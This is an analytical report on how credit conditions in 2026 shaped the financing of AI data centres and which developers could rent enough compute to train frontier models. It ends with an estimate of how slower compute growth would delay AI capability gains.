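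Some neocloud executives say timing is a third problem. In a sponsored article in The Information in May, Charles Fisher, Lambda's finance chief, called it "less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem", because a data centre takes years to build and customers appear much faster. CoreWeave's Nick Robbins said on the same occasion that investors would always fund a project whose customers had investment-grade ratings. Both men have an interest in sounding creditworthy, but events that autumn tested Robbins's claim.

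### How credit tightened in 2026

Banks usually cap the share of their lending that can go to one borrower or industry. A bank at its cap turns down new loans whatever interest the borrower offers, so interest rates don't fully reflect the shortage of credit. By May 2026 some banks were close to their caps. JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG had spent months trying to sell parts of a $38 billion loan package for Oracle-linked data centres in Texas and Wisconsin, according to The Decoder's summary of Financial Times reporting. Some banks reportedly tried to sell their parts at a discount.

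A bank can also keep a loan and pay an investor to bear some of the losses, an arrangement called a significant risk transfer. If the investor covers the first 10% of losses on a $1 billion pool of loans, the bank loses nothing until losses exceed $100 million, and the transfer frees capacity for new lending. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers* reports that both banks were looking for such investors in late November. These deals may be hard to sell. Frank Benhamou of the investment firm Cheyne Capital considers them riskier than most risk transfers, because a few operators account for most of the loans and construction can fail.

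Private credit funds, which also lend to data centres, borrow part of their money from banks. By July large American banks had raised the interest rate on these loans from about 1.75–1.8 percentage points above SOFR to as much as 2, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Banks Are Pulling Back* (2026). Banks were worried that AI would hurt software companies the funds had lent to, and investors were withdrawing money from some funds, neither of which had much to do with rents.

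On 16 September the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate by a quarter of a point, to a range of 3.75% to 4%. Xinhua's *U.S. Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026) reports that this was the first rise since July 2023 and that all 12 voting members supported it because inflation was too high. A quarter of a point adds only about 1.5 cents to the break-even rent for a $70,000 system financed over five years. Long-term government bond yields matter more to builders who borrow for many years, and the ten-year yield had climbed above 5%.

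Borrowers also issued little new AI debt in September, about $23 billion compared with $113 billion in June. Mills (2026), in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects*, takes this as a sign that investors were tiring of AI. According to 高, Morgan Stanley called it a pause, explaining that companies had borrowed heavily early in the year, some projects were waiting for permits, and higher interest rates had forced others to renegotiate. Morgan Stanley arranges many such deals and has an interest in seeing more of them, but the evidence supports its explanation fairly well. September was the second-lowest month of 2026, and the boom had continued after the lowest. Several very large companies also raised money again in October and November.

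Riskier borrowers fared much worse in the autumn. In October the yield on CoreWeave's debt rose above 15%, compared with about 10% for its unsecured bonds in the summer, and about $18 billion of loans for an Oracle data-centre campus fell to distressed prices. 董 reports that the cost of insuring the debt of Broadcom, SpaceX and Oracle against default rose to levels more typical of junk-rated companies. If lenders trust Broadcom less, they will charge more for the loans it guarantees.

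Banks and investors became warier of AI debt in the first week of November, when the Nasdaq 100 index lost $2.5 trillion of market value in one day. On 9 November Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reported that lenders were testing whether projects could survive a recession and checking whether contracts would let a large customer cut its payments or leave. Two unnamed sources said that some lenders had become reluctant in the previous few days to finance even deals supported by Anthropic or Google.

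The change was smaller for the hyperscalers. Spreads on their ten-year bonds had widened by about 50 basis points since January, but spreads for strong industrial companies with no link to AI had also widened, by about 20. Only about 30 basis points therefore reflect worries about AI, or $75 million a year on a $25 billion bond. Blakeley (2026), in *The AI boom is running out of credit*, reports a bigger change for the safest data-centre bonds, whose yields rose from below 5% at the start of the year to nearly 7%. A two-point rise in the whole cost of capital would add about 7% to the yearly charge on the training campus described earlier, which most customers could pay. The greater danger is that bond buyers will disappear. Blakeley says bank analysts expect new bonds to become much harder to sell as yields approach 8%.

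### Which borrowers still got money

Borrowers with good credit, or with customers who had it, could still raise large sums. *How Contracts Turn GPUs Into Investment-Grade Debt* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes a $1 billion loan that Lambda closed on 1 October, two weeks after the Federal Reserve raised interest rates. Two investment-grade customers backed the loan, which is consistent with Robbins's claim. *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal* (Morales, 2026) describes a much larger arrangement in which another company buys the chips and SpaceX leases them for five years. The lenders worried that SpaceX might launch the chips into orbit, where nobody could repossess them.

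The table adds rates from Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*. Fermi develops power and data-centre sites.

| Borrower | What the lenders rely on | Interest rate or yield |
|---|---|---|
| Lambda, October 2026 | Two investment-grade customers | 6.78% |
| SpaceX, autumn 2026 | SpaceX's own credit | 8.28% |
| Fermi, 2026 | Turbines and other equipment | 12.3% to 16.9% |
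| CoreWeave, October 2026 | Existing debt, at market prices | Above 15% |

Loans against chips hadn't obviously become smaller as a share of cost either. SpaceX has to pay the first 15% of the cost itself, and its lenders cover the other 85%. CoreWeave's August loan covered 70% of the cost of its GPUs, at the lower end of what banks were offering in July. These examples don't include borrowers who were turned away, and the SpaceX lenders were relying on the company at least as much as on the chips.

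Reuters reports that the neocloud Nebius dropped a plan to issue high-yield bonds in October but borrowed $3.5 billion from Citigroup, secured by assets. Morgan Stanley's strategists expect more secured borrowing, according to EconoTimes' *Lower-Rated AI Firms May Rely More on Secured Financing*. They predict that the four biggest hyperscalers will keep to their investment plans, while weaker companies may have to spend less.

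Epoch AI's main conclusion therefore still held after the autumn, but only narrowly. *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026) reports that Bank of America's analysts still thought in late October that capital was ample for investment-grade companies and for projects with suppliers' guarantees. The SpaceX deal was also larger than Anthropic's $34.5 billion deal. But later deals were expected to be cheaper, and so far they haven't been. SpaceX paid almost as much as the investors in Anthropic's riskiest tranche received. If the reluctance that Reuters found lasts, even a supplier's guarantee may no longer be enough to secure funding.

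OpenAI's difficulty raising money also counts against the idea that any leading lab can find funding. It had commitments for about $11 billion of the $30 billion it wanted in its latest funding round, and cut the target to $20 billion. The round was for equity, which investors price on expected profit rather than the safety of a lease, so it doesn't directly test a claim about debt. But a lab still needs equity to cover its losses while its suppliers borrow on its behalf.

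Companies that fear a shortage of capital can make it worse by raising money before they need it. A committee of Meta's board argued that the company had enough money for now but should raise more "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market", and Meta announced plans to sell $95 billion of shares. If other large companies do the same, less capital will be left for smaller borrowers.

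Across the industry, physical supply probably still limited construction more than money did in autumn 2026. Nvidia's revenue reached $115.8 billion in its third quarter, and Microsoft was spending less than planned because other companies had delivered capacity late. Ma reports that a handful of hyperscalers expected to invest $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. The best evidence that money was becoming the tighter limit is the reports of unsold Nvidia servers in late November, but rents for small clusters were also falling, so either scarce credit or weaker demand could explain the unsold servers.

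Whether money or physical supply will limit construction in 2027 is harder to predict. The investment bank Goldman Sachs expects hyperscalers to issue $420 billion of debt that year, up from $250 billion in fiscal 2026. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, has warned that capital could become the biggest constraint on AI, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang has called demand from neoclouds "off the charts" but capital scarce. Both men sell chips, so they have an incentive to attribute weak orders to a lack of financing rather than a lack of demand. On the other hand, Chris Poggi, a finance lawyer, told Reuters that debt investors were deciding whether they had lent all they would this year, and some of them may be able to lend more in January.

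### How credit and rents affect each other

High rents don't show that builders can raise enough money, even when a chip pays for itself in nine months, because scarce credit can itself raise rents. If it left the world with 5% less capacity than there would otherwise have been, and the elasticity of demand were 0.5, rents would be about 11% higher. Companies that already owned chips would earn more, while those that couldn't borrow to buy them would miss out on the higher rents.

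The high rents of autumn 2026 probably had causes other than tighter credit. Monthly new AI borrowing fell by 80% between June and September, and the B200's rent then rose by almost half by early November. But a loan agreed in September pays for chips that go into service months later, so builders were still installing equipment they had financed when credit was easy. If the tightening of late 2026 reduces capacity, the effect on rents should appear during 2027.

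Higher rents would normally encourage lenders to return, which limits how long a shortage can last. They return slowly because they care about the rent in a loan's last years, when the old chips will be competing with new ones bought in response to high rents.

Falling rents can start a more dangerous sequence, in which lenders lend less and builders buy fewer systems. Suppose investors stop funding a group of AI start-ups, and demand for rented chips drops by 10%. With the short-run elasticities used earlier, rents fall by about 17%. A lender that had assumed the $70,000 system would rent for $3.00 an hour now assumes $2.50, so it lends about $44,000 instead of $57,000. The builder has to put up $26,000 per system instead of $13,000, so the same amount of its own money buys half as many.

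The loss of demand lowers rents at once. The drop in construction eventually raises them, because fewer new chips compete with the old ones, but this takes a year or more, since the chips already in service stay there and those on order keep arriving for months. Loan payments fall due in the meantime. TradeIdea's *The GPU Debt Trap* (2026) adds that the borrower, the lender and the company that guaranteed the chips' resale value all have to revalue the same hardware at the same time.

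Whether this grows into an investment bust depends largely on where labs and start-ups get the money to rent compute. If it comes from investors, a credit scare cuts the demand for compute as well as the supply, and rents can keep falling. Demand should hold up better if the money comes from their own customers. Mills reports that Anthropic brought in more cash than it spent in the third quarter, so it is moving towards paying with customers' money. OpenAI's funding round suggests that it still depends more on investors.

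The research firm Gartner estimates that data-centre owners together need $8.5 trillion of cumulative revenue by the end of the decade to justify their investments, and that AI will bring them no more than $3.6 trillion. That gap would be alarming even if the forecast were quite wrong, but it leaves out what the newest sites will earn after 2030, and few people forecast AI revenue well in 2026. Gartner also predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030, including any that larger companies buy. Elon Musk, who competes with neoclouds for customers, has warned that hundreds could fail.

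Some of the losses would reach banks. Place (2026), in *AI might be in its bubble phase. How exposed are banks?*, warns that they could then spread to the rest of the economy, and Blakeley reports that the European Central Bank sees parallels with 2008. At JPMorgan, loans for data centres and some other kinds of property grew from 8% to 12% of commercial property loans in three years, reaching $29 billion. JPMorgan is the largest American bank and could absorb a loss on part of that. But a bank that has lost money on some data centres will lend less for new ones, including sound projects, and construction could slow for years even if demand for AI recovers quickly.

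### The telecoms boom

The usual comparison is with the late 1990s, when telephone and internet companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent money to their own customers, much as Nvidia now guarantees neoclouds' income. When investors lost confidence in 2000 and 2001, many of those customers failed, and the equipment makers lost sales as well as the money they had lent.

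Parekh puts peak AI investment so far at 3.6% of American GDP, compared with 2.2% for railways and 1.1% for the internet and telecoms. However, more of the AI money comes from very profitable companies, and customers are using most of the chips, whereas much of the fibre laid in the telecoms boom went unused for years. A similar glut would occur only if demand for compute grew far more slowly than builders expect.

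If that happened, less would be left to salvage. Buried fibre lasts for decades, and companies that bought it cheaply after the crash used it to serve the internet of the 2000s. Chips from a failed data centre would lose most of their value within a few years, so they would be of little use if demand recovered slowly. The building and grid connection would last much longer. Because the wait for power exceeds five years in some regions, the connection might be the most valuable asset the lenders recovered.

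## Who can obtain enough computing capacity to train frontier models

Lenders' caution also affects which developers get the available chips. Cloud companies can borrow more easily when a customer commits for five years. A customer that wants the same chips for one year usually pays more per hour and pays much of the total in advance. Small projects can manage on those terms, but a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips at once, and few developers can afford that many on short contracts.

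### What a short commitment costs

*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the prices that data-centre owners disclose for contracts of different lengths. The last column of the table converts these into rough hourly prices, using SemiAnalysis's estimate that 50 megawatts supports about 24,000 GPUs in GB300 systems. IREN and Nscale are neoclouds.

| Contract | Length | Price per megawatt per year | Price per GPU-hour |
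|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's short contracts | 3–6 months | About $40 million | $9.50 |
| IREN's recent contracts | 3 years | Over $20 million | Over $4.75 |
| Nvidia renting from IREN | 5 years | $18.2–18.7 million | $4.35–4.45 |
| Nscale's average | 5 years or more | $13.45 million | $3.20 |
| Microsoft renting from IREN | 5 years | $9.7 million | $2.30 |

Contract length explains only part of these differences. The contracts cover different chips, and Microsoft signed with IREN in November 2025, when rents were near their low. The companies may also measure megawatts differently. SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google allow the same 90-day exit, but Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic pays about $5.27 per GPU-hour and Google $11.46.

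Prices for the same chip on the same date give a cleaner comparison. In July, Nishball and colleagues estimated that renting a GPU in a GB300 system cost $6.75 an hour on a one-year contract, or about $4.00 an hour at a price fixed for six years. Even this gap overstates the extra cost of renting one year at a time, because one-year rents will probably fall over those six years.

The customer's credit rating has a fairly small effect on borrowing costs. IREN borrowed at about 7.1% to serve Microsoft and at 9.0% to serve customers without investment-grade ratings, a difference that adds only about 11 cents an hour to the cost of the $70,000 GPU system from earlier sections. Deposits matter more. Microsoft prepaid about a third of the cost of its GPUs, while IREN's recent customers have prepaid 45% to 55%.

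### What four developers must offer

| Developer | Security for the lender | Money up front | Usual contract | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | Its own credit rating | A third or more of GPU costs when renting | Owns sites, or rents for five years | Whole campuses at the lowest cost |
| Frontier lab with a guarantor | Its revenue and a supplier's guarantee | Varies, since suppliers often finance the chips | Five years or more | Very large dedicated clusters |
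| Well-funded start-up | Cash from investors | Up to 100% of the contract | One to three years | Hundreds or thousands of chips, often late |
| University or small open-model group | Little beyond its grant | Little or none | By the hour or month | Dozens of chips, if any are in stock |

A hyperscaler can build data centres using cash flow and cheap bonds, but it still prepays when it rents computing capacity. According to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026), Microsoft will pay Nebius up to $17.39 billion by October 2031, about 40% of it up front. Those payments depend on Nebius delivering working GPUs, and Microsoft can cancel parts of the deal if Nebius misses its deadlines. A start-up could lose its deposit if a neocloud like Nebius failed, so it would want the same protection, but it has less bargaining power to get it.

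A frontier lab without a credit rating can obtain computing capacity by relying on another company's credit. In October 2026, Anthropic's suppliers and lenders announced a $63 billion deal, nearly twice the size of the June one. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone will fund a company that buys Broadcom chips and leases them to Anthropic from 2027. Broadcom will absorb losses if Anthropic defaults. In other deals, according to SemiAnalysis, a hyperscaler signs the contract with a neocloud and resells the capacity to a lab, which gets clusters of 50 to 100 megawatts or more and a say in their design.

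Even a start-up with plenty of cash may struggle to rent enough computing capacity. Many want a large cluster for a short time, to train a model, raise more money and rent again. Nishball and colleagues found that these companies had to accept longer contracts or bigger deposits than they wanted, fewer or different GPUs, and start dates far in the future. Some of the few remaining one-year rentals also required full prepayment. Tunguz reported that CoreWeave had already raised its minimum contract from one year to three by April.

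At the July prices, a start-up renting 10,000 GPUs for one year would owe $591 million, all of it at the start. A lab that rents the same number for six years at $4.00 per GPU-hour commits to $2.1 billion, but with a 20% deposit it pays only $420 million at the start. The start-up needs more cash upfront for one year than the lab needs for six. If the start-up's investors want a 25% yearly return, prepaying also raises the real cost of the year by about 12%, because the company pays on average six months earlier than if it paid as it used the GPUs.

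These deposits have become an important source of money for neoclouds. In the second quarter of 2026, Nebius lost $190.4 million but took in $2.2 billion of cash from operations, mostly because customers paid in advance, according to The Next Web's *Nebius revenue grew 454%*. In effect, the start-ups' investors are lending to the neoclouds. The Information's *Why Compute Needs a Big Down Payment* reports that the start-up behind the AI assistant Instinct was in talks to raise $1 billion as it faced capacity problems. At July prices, $1 billion would prepay a year's use of about 17,000 GPUs.

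Smaller purchases are easier to pay for. In June, a reseller quoted in *As Neocloud GPU Demand Surges, Partners Are Winning AI Deals* (Haranas and Martin, 2026) gave the example of renting 1,000 B300s for a year at $5 per GPU-hour, or about $45 million. At the late-November spot price of $10.85, the same rental would cost $95 million. Some smaller labs sign long contracts. Cohere agreed to pay the cloud company Boost Run $525.6 million over five years, according to Compute Forecast's *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal*, which would cover about 3,000 GPUs at $4.00 per GPU-hour.

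A university or small open-model group usually can't promise five years of payments or raise a large deposit. It can rent chips by the hour if any are available. In spring 2026 SemiAnalysis had trouble finding even 64 H100s or H200s, and half the providers it asked had sold out. At the median posted rate of early November, 64 H100s cost $2.2 million a year. Those 64 chips would need about five years to repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3, which used roughly 2.8 million GPU-hours. Public supercomputers and donated cloud credits help some academics but rarely provide as much computing capacity as a frontier lab has.

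### What a frontier training run costs

Labs rarely publish the cost of a training run, but multiplying the number of chips by the hours used and the hourly rent per chip gives a rough figure. A run using 100,000 GPUs in GB300 systems for 90 days would take 216 million GPU-hours. That cluster would have about a seventh of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

| How the developer rents | Price per GPU-hour | Cost of the run | Smallest possible commitment |
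|---|---|---|---|
| Six-year contract | $4.00 | $0.9 billion | $21 billion |
| One-year contract | $6.75 | $1.5 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Spot | $10.85 | $2.3 billion | $2.3 billion |

The spot price is for a B300 in late November and the other prices date from July, so the table exaggerates the difference. Nobody could rent 100,000 chips at the spot price without driving it up. The run is cheapest under the six-year contract, but the developer then has to find a use for another $20 billion of chip time. A lab with millions of paying users can serve them on those chips after the run ends, but a start-up with no product can't.

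The cost of a frontier training run is also rising quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the computing used for the largest language-model runs grows by a factor of four to five each year, although it has little data on closed models after early 2025. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so on that trend the cost would more than triple annually.

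A lab has to pay for the final training run and for the many experiments that show which run is worth doing. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, mostly on research and development, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Less than a third went to serving customers. A rival with $1 billion could perhaps pay for one large run, but Anthropic spent more than $4 billion on research compute in those six months.

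### What the leading labs have promised to pay

In the 10 November 2026 amendment to its stock-market listing filings, Anthropic disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half falls due before the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest by 2045. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from the end of September. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, equivalent to $68 billion a year, so without further growth those payments would exceed its revenue.

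Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). In mid-November it also set terms for selling up to $64.35 billion of shares.

Some of the $900.9 billion is not firm, and the total is incomplete. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of a slightly earlier total is conditional or can be cancelled. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments outside that earlier total.

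Even Anthropic had to buy about half of its third-quarter compute ($5.0 billion of $9.9 billion) on short contracts. The company says such compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year deals. Compute spending rose to 58% of revenue, from 48% in the previous quarter. If the short-term compute had cost half as much, the share would have been about 44%, and Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $1.9 billion instead of a $567 million loss.

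How Anthropic plans helps explain why it needed this expensive capacity. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows its revenue. It plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile, so that it can still pay if demand is weak. In most of the other scenarios, a lab that plans this way will want more compute than it ordered and will have to buy the rest at short notice. Anthropic could afford to do that, but a smaller lab might have to turn customers away.

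Anthropic now plans to replace its short-term compute with sites that partners build and run for it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company will pay $125.2 billion in rent for these sites under five-year leases. Suppliers may finance much of what Anthropic buys, with up to $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

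Less is public about OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic's third-quarter spending was equivalent to almost $40 billion a year. xAI, now part of SpaceX, aims to expand its Colossus 2 site to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s. SpaceX has agreed to lease $43 billion of Nvidia chips, but it also has contracts to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. These figures are not comparable with Anthropic's $900.9 billion, which covers almost two decades.

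### Products that labs dropped or limited

The compute shortage of spring 2026 affected even the leading labs, despite their large budgets. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of "things we're not pursuing because we don't have enough compute", in remarks Tunguz quotes from the Wall Street Journal. Anthropic limited its newest model to about 40 organisations, partly because of limited capacity and partly for security reasons.

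OpenAI probably had more compute than any other lab a few months before it cancelled products, so a lack of credit can't fully explain the cancellations. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even hyperscalers' record capital spending wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, partly because some of the money paid for future capacity. Investors had also become wary of OpenAI's heavy spending and preferred Anthropic's restraint. Within months, Anthropic was renting expensive short-term capacity and signing some of the largest compute contracts in the industry.

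### How much compute the largest companies hold

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Much of these companies' compute runs advertising systems or serves outside customers. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute five frontier developers used in December 2025, measured by the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power.

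| Developer | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together the five used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Epoch AI's main estimate is that the equivalent of 16 million H100s was in service at the time, which would give the five a share of 38%. That estimate assumes new chips take three months to enter service. If they take six months, only 12 million were running and the share was about half.

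OpenAI and Anthropic alone had 15% to 20% of the world's compute, and their share is rising. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two labs start with 20% and their share grows by a third each year, reaching about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. That pace can't continue for long, but it could leave much less for other developers by the end of the decade.

### Whether finance causes the concentration

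The hyperscalers' share of compute probably rose partly because they can build from cash flow, and partly because Google and Amazon design their own chips, which makes them less dependent on Nvidia. The rise came before credit tightened in autumn 2026, so the tightening can't have caused it.

Anthropic reached the frontier without a credit rating but with help from companies that own data centres, which supports the idea that finance matters. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, lists $8.0 billion of convertible notes that Amazon bought between 2023 and 2025, plus a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic, which warns in its filing that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about its plans from its orders.

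Money isn't enough, however. Meta owned about 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, and was still trying to catch up. SpaceX had the money to build Colossus 1 but ended up renting it to a rival. Meta thought it lacked people. It offered leading researchers huge pay packages and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute", so access to chips helps a lab recruit as well as train models. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter, about a sixth of what it spent on compute. Data may matter too, since a lab with a billion users, such as OpenAI, can learn from how they use its models.

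When Broadcom or Nvidia decides whose credit to support, it is also deciding who gets its chips. The largest labs also make chips scarcer for everyone else. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of the tight supply and higher rental prices in spring 2026.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later*, reports that Nvidia's minimum-rent programme opens GPUs to start-ups that couldn't afford them before. If Nvidia's $36 billion of commitments bought capacity at the same price as its SharonAI deal, they would cover about 295,000 GPUs. If those were Blackwell chips, they would have more computing power than SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025. But many neoclouds will divide these GPUs among many customers, so the programme will probably help hundreds of companies run and adapt models before it helps one of them train a frontier model.

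Chinese labs provide the best evidence that a developer can stay close to the frontier with much less money. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also judged in May that open-weight models such as DeepSeek's were not far behind in quality. Several of the six firms belong to large companies, so they can spend more than their AI revenue suggests. Following a few months behind is also cheaper than leading, because the leader has already shown which approaches work.

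Finance therefore seems to limit frontier training to fewer companies mainly because only some of those with strong researchers can also afford years of compute. Long contracts and deposits exclude many more developers than high interest rates do. The effect should be strongest when chips are scarce, because neoclouds can then choose their customers. If rents for small clusters keep falling, as SpaceX's did in November, one-year rentals may return even if lenders stay cautious.

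### Using a model without training one

Far more people can use a frontier model than can train one. A user needs no credit rating or long contract and pays only for tokens. In late November, Anthropic's tokens cost an average of $0.75 per million, so a research group with $10,000 could buy about 13 billion. Competition has lowered prices for these users. According to Nolan, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

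Businesses that run models on rented chips also face some of the pressure that labs do. Aran Khanna of Archera, which helps customers manage cloud commitments, said in December that AI was forcing multiyear commitments for GPUs (Stevens, 2026, *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era*). Khanna has a commercial interest in saying this, but the claim is consistent with the terms that neoclouds were asking for.

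Access to someone else's model is also less secure than owning one. A lab can raise its prices or restrict a new model to selected customers, as Anthropic did in April. Nobody can take back an open-weight model that a group has downloaded, and 64 GPUs are enough to adapt many such models to a new task. But the group still depends on another company to pay for the next model. It also can't rerun the original training with different data to find out why the model behaves as it does, because that would require the large cluster it couldn't rent.

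## How slower growth in computing capacity would affect AI progress

If compute grows more slowly, AI models should improve more slowly too, because labs use it both to train models and to test new ideas. Until 2025, progress and compute grew at similar rates. In 2026, models improved faster than compute growth seems to explain, so the effect of a financing shock on progress depends on what else was driving the improvement.

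### A model that ties progress to compute

The most explicit estimate is in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). They measure progress by the time horizon, a metric devised by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a task takes skilled humans when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Between 2019 and 2025, the best models' time horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months.

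Their first equation says that the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C*, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

If a better algorithm gets the same result from half the computing, *A* doubles. The second equation describes how algorithms improve, and comes from a standard economic model of research:

yearly increase in *A* = *k* × *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

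*E* is the compute that labs use for experiments and *k* is a constant. A larger *λ* means extra experiments help more, and a larger *β* means new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. The equation leaves out researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assume that a lack of compute limits research more than a lack of people does.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

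growth rate of *A* = *k* × *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

Suppose *E* grows steadily. If algorithms are improving slowly, the top of the fraction outgrows the bottom and improvement speeds up. If they are improving quickly, the bottom outgrows the top and improvement slows down. The growth rate settles where top and bottom grow equally fast, which economists call the steady state:

growth rate of *A* = (*λ*/*β*) × growth rate of *E*

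While compute is growing this quickly, algorithms get close to the steady state within months. If labs also keep the same split between training and experiments, the two equations combine into one:

growth rate of *Y* = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth rate of compute

Here *γ* is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Because time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, *γ* must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. These are compound rates, so compute that doubles every year grows half as fast as compute that quadruples every year.

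Whitfill and colleagues estimate *γ* at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for *λ*/*β* at OpenAI. If compute grows fourfold a year, these values imply that the horizon grows about 3.4-fold a year and doubles every 6.8 months. This is very close to the seven months METR measured, but both inputs are so uncertain that some of the agreement must be luck.

### The test on Llama and Qwen, and the 2033 projection

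Whitfill and colleagues tested whether *γ* is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two open-weight families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in one family use nearly the same algorithms, so differences between them come mainly from compute. If the theory is right, plotting horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, with the same slope.

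A single slope roughly fitted all 30 data points. Its R² was 0.906, meaning that it explained 91% of the variation left after allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The lines flattened for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text instead of using more text for bigger models. Correcting for that raised the R² to 0.949.

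This is modest support, because the test covers only two model families and the researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks. Later reasoning models relied on heavy reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Neither family in the test relied on it, so the slope might be quite different for those later models.

The projection combined this relationship with OpenAI's spending forecasts, which The Information reported in September 2025. Those forecasts implied slower compute growth from about 2028. On that path, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones would be delayed more because more years of slow growth would come before them. If the flattening at the top is real, the delays would be longer, and a one-week horizon would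 arrive seven years late instead of two.

Those dates are now obsolete. Spending plans have changed, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached as much as 27 hours for public models. A month of work is about 167 hours, so at that pace models would reach a one-month horizon around September 2027, or in mid-2028 if the growth rate halved immediately. The delay would be nine months instead of four years, mainly because the milestone is much closer.

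### Turning a financing shock into a delay

If a shock leaves a lab with less compute than it planned, the delay is the time its compute would have taken to grow by the missing amount:

delay in years = log(planned compute / actual compute) / log(yearly growth factor)

In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the time horizon falls behind by the same number of months once algorithms have adjusted. A growth factor of four a year is reasonable for a leading lab, since Anthropic's compute costs have risen just over fourfold a year since 2023.

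If more expensive financing raises the cost of each unit of compute by 11%, as in the earlier loan examples, a lab with a fixed budget gets 10% less compute and falls just under one month behind. If lenders cut their advance rate from 80% to 50%, also as in those examples, a builder can buy two units of capacity instead of five, which is a delay of about eight months.

The eight-month delay applies only to builders that depend on such loans and to labs that can't rent elsewhere. The five largest hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI compute. Even if all new capacity outside those five depended on these loans, and nobody bought the chips that the borrowers gave up, world capacity would be about 17% below plan, a delay of about seven weeks. When chips are scarce, other buyers take the chips that borrowers give up, so the worldwide delay is shorter.

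Both examples are one-off delays, which stop growing once builders have adjusted. A lasting fall in the growth rate would instead put compute further behind plan every year. The table shows how many months compute would fall behind a plan of fourfold growth, assuming builders kept all the chips they already had.

| Change | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Unit cost rises 11% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
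| Capacity per dollar of equity falls from 5 to 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Growth falls to threefold a year | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Growth falls to twofold a year | 6 | 18 |

After three years, a fairly mild fall in the growth rate costs about as much time as the severe cut in lending.

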